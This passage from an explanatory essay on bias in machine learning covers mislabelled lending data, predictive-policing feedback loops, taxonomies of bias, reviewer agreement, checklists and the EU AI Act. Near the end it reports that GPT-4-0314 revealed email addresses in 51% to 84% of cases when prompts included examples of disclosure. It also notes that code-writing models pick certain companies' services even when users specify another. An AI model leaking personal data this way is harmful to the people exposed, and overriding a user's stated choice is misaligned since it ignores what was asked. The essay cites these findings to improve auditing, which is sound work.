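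The correction in the last row fails because it relies on the faulty labels. We can compare the group with 100 misrecorded repayers to a second group of 500, in which clerks correctly recorded all 400 repayers. A model that perfectly reproduces the records will approve 300 people in the first group and 400 in the second. It passes the test of equal treatment because it approves every recorded repayer in both groups. But it approves only 75% of the real repayers in the first group, compared with 100% in the second.

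Equal approval rates would add 100 approvals to the misrecorded group. In the simulation, the error lowered everyone's score in that group by about the same amount, so a lower cut-off approved the people the error had excluded. Baumann and colleagues warn that separate cut-offs would work less well when the errors depend on other variables. If the clerks' errors were unrelated to borrowers' scores, about 50 of the extra loans would go to people who would repay and about 50 to people who would default. If the records were correct, all 100 would go to defaulters.

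Favier and colleagues propose judging a correction by the model's accuracy in an imagined fair world. They cite Wick and colleagues, who began with artificial data in which both groups had the same rate of good outcomes, then added wrong labels and selection bias. Models trained on the biased data with a fairness correction were sometimes more accurate on the original data than models trained without one. A correction that appears to reduce accuracy may therefore only reduce agreement with bad records. But Favier and colleagues also prove that minimising a measure of unfairness does not always recover the fair world, even when that world meets the same standard of fairness. The result depends on which bias distorted the data and which kind of equality held beforehand, so a lender needs to make an assumption about group differences before choosing a correction.

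### Predictive policing

Some police departments use software to predict where crime will occur and decide where to send patrols. Such a system can form a feedback loop:

1. Police records show more crime in one area, perhaps because officers patrolled it more in the past.
2. The software predicts more crime there, and the department sends more officers.
3. The officers discover offences that they would have missed in an area with fewer patrols.
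4. These offences enter the records and raise the next prediction.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with drug crimes in Oakland, California. They compared 2010 police records with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other places. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial policing program, for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

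So far, the algorithm had only reproduced a pattern in the records. To test the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes found in targeted places by 20% and added them to the data for later predictions. The predicted crime rate in those places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation does not show how much extra crime real patrols would find.

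The Markup (2021), an investigative technology news organisation, points out that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. Other critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime, and that the estimates placed drug users at home, though people do not always use drugs there. Lum replied, in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* from the human rights research group HRDAG, that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. Lum also argued that the loop does not depend on those estimates, since targeted patrols would make even representative data unrepresentative.

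Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop mathematically. In their model, one officer visits area A or area B each day, and the chance of visiting an area equals its share of past crime records. If the officer discovers a crime, that area gains a record. On any day, therefore,

chance of a new record for A = A's share of records × A's crime rate

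If the two crime rates are equal, A's share settles at a random value that depends on the starting records, and collecting more records never reveals that the areas are alike. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B's share eventually approaches 100%, but extremely slowly because the rates are so close. Starting from 50 records in each area and ignoring chance, B would need nearly 4,000 years of daily patrols to have twice as many records as A. The loop runs faster when the rates differ more, or when the software discards old records, as PredPol does.

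Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimated rates of drug use in Oakland. When they compared the two areas with the most records, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols. After 1,000 simulated days, with 1% of records disappearing each day, it received all of them.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they do not depend on where officers go. If reports and discoveries count equally, the model's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct share. If reports have a tenth of the weight of discoveries, the share rises to 78%. Both figures assume that residents in each area report crime in proportion to its true rate.

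The proposed correction is to discard a share of each area's discovered crimes in proportion to its patrols. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%, and the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. The officer discovers 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves nine for each. Giving crimes less weight as patrols increase would serve the same purpose, and resembles the weighting of survey respondents. In simulations, the correction brought patrols close to the correct shares, and it worked on PredPol without changes to the software, although the predictions remained noisy.

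This corrects for how often officers visit an area, but not for how likely they are to record an offence once there. If officers search more people per patrol in A, the filtered records will still overstate A's crime. Ensign and colleagues assume that discovered and reported crimes follow the true rates, and acknowledge that their solution may not work otherwise.

The fairness of the software also depends on what it replaces. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol's method with hot spots policing, an older approach that sends officers where recent crimes are densest. They simulated each for 300 days in Baltimore, in eight settings. Both developed feedback loops. PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven settings and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five, but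 its bias grew faster. In some settings, the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland. The simulation treated recorded crime as all crime, so it could not detect unfairness already in the records.

Semsar and colleagues also describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. This is evidence against the claim that the algorithm was worse than the analysts, but both could have shared a bias, and the trial did not examine the effects of long-term use.

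### Why a loop has no single stage

Researchers have disagreed about whether bias in predictive policing comes from the data or the model. According to Semsar and colleagues, Akpinar's team blamed the data because two different models predicted too few hotspots in districts of Bogotá where victims seldom reported crime. Chapman's team blamed the model because PredPol's method produced hotspots even from randomly distributed crimes. But no hotspots formed when Chapman's team stopped the predictions from affecting later data, so in that experiment neither the data nor the model was enough to cause the bias without this feedback.

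*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five feedback loops by what a decision changes. The table applies them to lending.

| Loop | Step that changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | s | Members of a group that the lender often refuses stop applying |
| Individual | X and Y | A refused applicant cannot buy a van for work and earns less |
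| Feature | r | A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default |
| Outcome | t | A high predicted risk leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |
| Model | f, the learned function | Only approved applicants' outcomes enter the next training data |

One refusal can set off several of these loops, and a loop can turn one kind of bias into another. Suppose 10% of borrowers in each of two groups default when the interest rate is 8%, but clerical errors make the default rate look like 15% in one group. The bank charges that group 12% interest, and at that rate 15% of its members do default. The clerks then stop making mistakes. An auditor who checks the new records will find them accurate and may conclude that the group is riskier, or that the gap is a historical bias from outside the bank. Correcting the old files would not help the people who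 have already defaulted. To find out how much its higher interest rate contributes to the gap, the bank could offer the 8% rate to some randomly chosen members of the group and count how many repay.

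## Whether a list of biases can be complete

A list of biases is complete only if every systematic departure from a standard fits at least one entry. An auditor with a list of the seven biases could easily misclassify the defaults that the bank caused by charging one group more, because no entry describes harm from a lender's own prices. Adding "feedback loop" would cover this case, but others might still be missing.

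### New standards and new stages

Because bias is a departure from a norm, each new norm makes a new kind of bias possible. Basha and colleagues include a recent example, provider bias, in their review of faults in AI-written code. When language models write programs, they tend to choose the services of certain companies, such as Google or Amazon, even when the user has specified another. Such a program may work well and treat every ethnic group alike, but it is biased when judged by a norm of neutrality between suppliers. A list concerned with race and sex would leave out this kind of bias.

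A list of biases gets shorter when it drops one of the norms used to judge what counts as bias. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) defines bias as systematic error and describes over forty sources of it. It excludes real, well-studied differences between populations, however unfair, so by its definition an accurate record of such a difference contains no bias. Yet when it fits another review's categories into its own stages, it places historical bias under data collection.

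A defender of lists can reply that a new norm need not involve a new mechanism. If a model favours Amazon because Amazon's services appear in more of the programs in its training data, the cause may be representation bias, judged by an unfamiliar standard. This reply supports lists that sort biases by where they enter the pipeline, but pipelines change too. *The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) describes 30 types of bias and adds stages that older systems usually lacked. Developers of generative AI first train a model on a huge general dataset, then adapt it with smaller datasets, written instructions or human feedback.

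Some new practices fit the old categories. If a language model labels real loan applications and misreads those in dialect, the labels have measurement bias. Synthetic data, which a program generates to supplement or replace real records, are harder to classify. An invented borrower has no real creditworthiness for a label to misstate, so an analyst can only compare the whole set of invented borrowers with real ones. Suppose each new generator learns from the last one's output and produces members of a minority at 90% of their share in its training data. A minority that made up 10% of the original records will make up 5.9% after five rounds. It becomes underrepresented although nobody sampled any people after the first round. The NIST glossary's entry for "data generation bias" covers any bias that arises from adding synthetic or redundant records, so it does not identify this mechanism.

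It is easy to make a complete list of biases. Every bias enters either before data collection ends or afterwards, so a list with those two entries is complete. But it is nearly useless, because biases under the same entry can need different remedies, as they did in the heart-attack model and the hiring model, which both went wrong before data collection ended. Adding an entry called "other" also makes a list complete, but it doesn't help anyone know what to look for.

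### Do three classes cover every causal error?

The best argument that a list of biases can be complete comes from epidemiology, where many researchers think that confounding, selection and measurement cover all systematic error in estimating a causal effect. Suppose a lender wants to know whether a free budgeting course reduces defaults. A quarter of its borrowers take the course, and a study covers some of the borrowers.

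| Default rates compared | With the course | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rates for people in the study | 6% | 15% | −9 points |
| Real rates for people in the study | 8% | 15% | −7 points |
| Real rates for all borrowers | 10% | 15% | −5 points |
| Rates if every borrower took the course, and if none did | 13% | 14% | −1 point |

The study suggests that the course cuts defaults by nine points, but the true effect is one point. Errors in the records account for two points of the gap, and differences between the study's members and other borrowers account for two more. The remaining four are confounding, because careful people were more likely to take the course. In general,

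apparent effect − true effect = measurement error + selection error + confounding

This equation always holds, because each row of the table starts where the previous one ended. The three classes are therefore exhaustive by construction, like "before" and "after", but they are more useful because each points to a different check: the bank statements, the borrowers missing from the study, and people's reasons for taking the course. The equation assumes that the analyst only compares averages in a very large study. A small study adds random error, and fitting a straight line to a curved relationship adds a further systematic error.

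The claim also covers only the size of one effect. As with the shop's loyalty programme, confounding is not an error if the lender only wants a prediction. A correct average of −1 could combine a fall of four points for half the borrowers with a rise of two for the other half. The lender could also estimate the effect perfectly but be wrong to study courses instead of its own interest rates. Historical bias is missing from the equation because it doesn't make an estimate inaccurate, and presentation bias at the decision step is missing because it arises after the estimate is made.

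Another omission is bias that arises between studies. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski begin their pipeline with the literature review and end it with publication. If 20 teams test a useless course and only the one that happens to find a benefit publishes, readers will be misled even if every team used an unbiased method. An epidemiologist could call this selection among studies, but that extends the class beyond the single study for which the equation was true.

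### Counting names

*Science mapping analysis characterizes 235 biases in biomedical research* (Chavalarias and Ioannidis, 2010) searched for 235 bias terms in 17,265,924 records from 1958 to 2008 in PubMed, a medical research database. Only 40 of the terms appeared in the titles or abstracts of more than 100 articles each. Some common terms, including confounding, selection bias and publication bias, were used more over time.

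Counting terms does not give the number of biases, because one bias can have several names and "selection bias" has at least two meanings. The length of a list also depends on how finely its author divides the subject. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski cite Choi and colleagues' catalogue of 109 biases in research, while epidemiology textbooks use three classes.

Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two rounds of trapping, and one could try the same with lists of biases. Suppose one list has 30 biases, another has 40, and 20 are on both. The second list includes two thirds of the first, so if it also includes two thirds of all biases, there are 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 between them, so about ten are missing. But this assumes that the authors worked independently and divided the subject into equally fine categories. In practice they borrow from earlier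 lists, as Mehrabi and colleagues did, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) studied how researchers use the word "bias". They collected 6,520 AI papers that mention bias and ran a topic model on the abstracts to find groups of words that tend to occur together. The model produced 39 topics, 24 of which recurred when they ran it again. They discarded six of these as incoherent or irrelevant and sorted the remaining 18 into four themes: algorithms (five topics), particular applications (six), data (four), and social and ethical questions (three).

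"Bias" means very different things across the topics. In brain imaging, a bias field is a smooth unevenness in a scan's brightness. In a neural network, a bias is an adjustable number added to a unit's input. Researchers who design search programs introduce bias deliberately. For example, a program that searches for a solution to a logic problem by changing one value at a time can finish sooner if it favours more promising changes instead of choosing purely at random.

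Jarrahi and colleagues conclude that the standard lists, including those of Suresh and Guttag, Mehrabi and colleagues, and NIST, need to expand. Their evidence supports this only in part. The adjustable numbers called biases in a neural network don't belong on a list of harms, since they share only a name with the other entries. A better candidate is "model bias" in reinforcement learning, where a program practises in a learned simulation that differs systematically from the real environment. The study's method also cannot show how many kinds of bias there are, because a rare kind would not form its own topic. It was also difficult to decide which topics concerned bias. Two of the researchers judged all 24 independently and agreed on 18 (75%).

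The NIST list includes at least one name without the bias it usually refers to. Schwartz and colleagues call the list "not exhaustive", but some of its entries are also faulty. The glossary gives "concept drift" and "emergent bias" the same definition, the use of a system outside its planned domain. Concept drift usually means that the relationship between features and outcomes has changed, which can happen within the planned domain, for instance when a recession makes a once-safe income level risky. "Error propagation" and "inherited bias" also share a definition.

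"Annotator reporting bias" and "human reporting bias" both refer to relying on automation instead of seeking information oneself, which is automation bias and has little to do with annotators or reporting. Reporting bias usually means that people record some events more readily than others. A reader who looked up reporting bias in the glossary would find the name but no warning about this problem. Merging these three pairs leaves at most 48 different meanings among the 51 terms in the NIST diagram.

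### Whether reviewers agree

Even a complete list would be of limited use if people applied it differently to the same case. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, where reviewers use standard tools to judge the risk of bias in clinical trials. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers agree on two thirds of trials but would have agreed on half by chance, their kappa is (0.67 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or about 0.33.

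In 2008 Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, introduced a tool for assessing risk of bias that included an item for "other bias". *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared ratings of 108 physical therapy trials by Cochrane reviewers and an outside panel. Agreement on the overall rating was barely above chance (kappa = 0.02). Much of the disagreement concerned missing information, since the Cochrane reviewers rated 45 trials as high-risk that the panel rated as unclear. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compared ratings of the same trials in different reviews and found better agreement on most items.

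The revised tool, RoB 2, replaced the old items with five fixed domains and a series of questions about each. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four raters apply it to 70 trials. The overall kappa was 0.16 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24).

| Tool and study | Item with the most agreement | Item with the least agreement |
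|---|---|---|
| Original tool, *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* | Generating the random sequence (0.62) | Other bias (−0.04) |
| Original tool, *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* | Concealing the allocation (0.82) | Blinding of participants and staff (−0.04) |
| RoB 2, Minozzi and colleagues (2020) | Randomisation process (0.45) | Deviations from the intended treatment (0.04) |

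Reviewers agree most about how a trial assigned patients to treatments, which published reports often state. They agree less when they must judge whether something mattered. The "other bias" item made the original list complete, but it had the lowest agreement in one study and a kappa of only 0.31 in the other.

These figures are limited as evidence about categories because the reviewers were judging how serious a risk was within a given domain. They might have agreed more about which domain a fault belonged to. Kappa can also be low when one rating is very common, even when reviewers agree on most trials. If two reviewers each rate 90% of trials as high-risk, they would agree on 82% by chance, so agreeing on 84% gives a kappa of only 0.11. This may matter here because *RoB 2*, the paper that introduced the revised tool, notes that reviewers using the original tool rated few trials as low-risk.

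More detailed rules can help raters agree. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, had four raters use the tool in a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a practice exercise on five studies, the kappa was −0.15. The team then wrote instructions for that review. The kappa rose to 0.11 for the first five studies and 0.42 for the other 11, while the average time per study fell from 168.5 minutes to 41. The practice and the writing took about 40 hours. The raters also gained experience, so the instructions may not explain all of the improvement. Because the instructions were specific to one review, another team's equally careful instructions could lead to different ratings.

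Basha and colleagues made their labels for biased code consistent partly by shortening their list of bias types. They started with 15 types from earlier research and kept the six that a reader could identify from a single piece of code, dropping measurement bias among others. They also wrote rules for choosing between the six types, such as that "threshold bias" requires a comparison with a cut-off and that "proxy bias" applies only if the code does not mention a protected attribute such as race. After five practice rounds of about 30 pieces of code each, two annotators agreed on about 98% of the labels. Basha and colleagues caution that this figure reflects their discussions and is not a formal measure of reliability.

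The rules also miss some faults. If a program rejects some applicants because of their race and others because of their postcode, the rule for proxy bias excludes the rejections based on postcode. The rules are not entirely consistent either, since the text limits representational bias to protected attributes but the labelling template has a version for other attributes.

### Checklists

Many organisations turn lists of biases into checklists. Michael Madaio and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design one for AI fairness. Fairness work at these companies often depended on individual advocates, and a checklist could give them a recognised process to point to. But the researchers warned that practitioners may misuse a checklist that does not fit their work. The study recorded what practitioners wanted from a checklist but did not test whether using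 one makes systems less biased.

Misuse of bias assessment tools is common in medicine. Minozzi (2022) found that many published reviews applied RoB 2 to whole trials, although its guidance says to apply it to each outcome. An assessor who knows which treatment a patient received can easily distort a pain score but can hardly distort a count of deaths, so a single rating for the trial would be wrong for one of the two outcomes.

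A completed checklist can also give false reassurance. Schwartz and colleagues give an example from American disability law, which protects individuals from being "screened out" by a test because of a disability. Suppose a program scores recorded interviews, and half of disabled applicants pass, as do half of other applicants. A checklist that covers only differences between groups would not reveal a problem. But the program may still have rejected three people solely because it could not process their speech.

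A listed problem can also escape notice if the test for it is weak. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, illustrate this with published results on whether GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, would reveal email addresses. It revealed none when asked directly, but the rate rose to 51% when the prompt included one example of a model disclosing an address, and to 84% with three examples. An auditor who ran only the first test could have marked privacy as passed. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for an auditing firm, count at least 74 lists of AI risks and argue that almost all of them only name the risks. Their own list shows a known but untested problem as an empty slot, which is more honest than leaving it out but can only reveal gaps that somebody has already thought of.

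People usually defend partial lists by saying that they prompt questions people would otherwise miss. Some evidence suggests that researchers focus on the right biases. MDedge's *Analysis reveals common sources of bias in scientific research* reports a study by Daniele Fanelli and colleagues, which found that the biases researchers discuss most also tend to be the largest, although it could compare only biases that already had names.

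Whether a partial list helps depends on how much it covers and on whether people stop looking when they reach the end. Suppose a system has one serious fault, which is equally likely to be any of ten kinds. A team without a checklist finds it 40% of the time, while a team with one finds a listed fault 80% of the time but never looks for any other kind.

| Kinds on the checklist | Chance of finding the fault | Chance if an open question also uncovers a quarter of unlisted faults |
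|---|---|---|
| Seven | 56% | 64% |
| Four | 32% | 47% |

The short checklist is worse than none unless it includes an open question, such as who might object to the system's decisions and by what standard. People outside the team may give better answers. Schwartz and colleagues advise against leaving impact assessments entirely to a system's developers, who are prone to confirmation bias and may have conflicting interests.

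### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes a similarly open approach. Article 10 covers the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit or rank job applicants. Providers must examine these data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose.

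Article 10 of the EU AI Act lists parts of the work that providers have to manage, rather than types of bias. These include design choices, the origin of the data, labelling, and assumptions about what the data measure. A provider therefore cannot excuse a discriminatory dataset on the grounds that its flaw had no name. But the duty to look for bias is tied to particular harms, so a preference for one cloud company would normally fall outside it. The article also covers only data. A misleading display would come under other provisions, such as Article 14 on human oversight, which mentions automation bias. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that the Act's rules for high-risk systems give evaluators little guidance on how to measure concepts like "fairness".

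Under the 2024 text, Article 10 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in listed areas such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The original dates may no longer be in force, so providers need to check the Act as amended.
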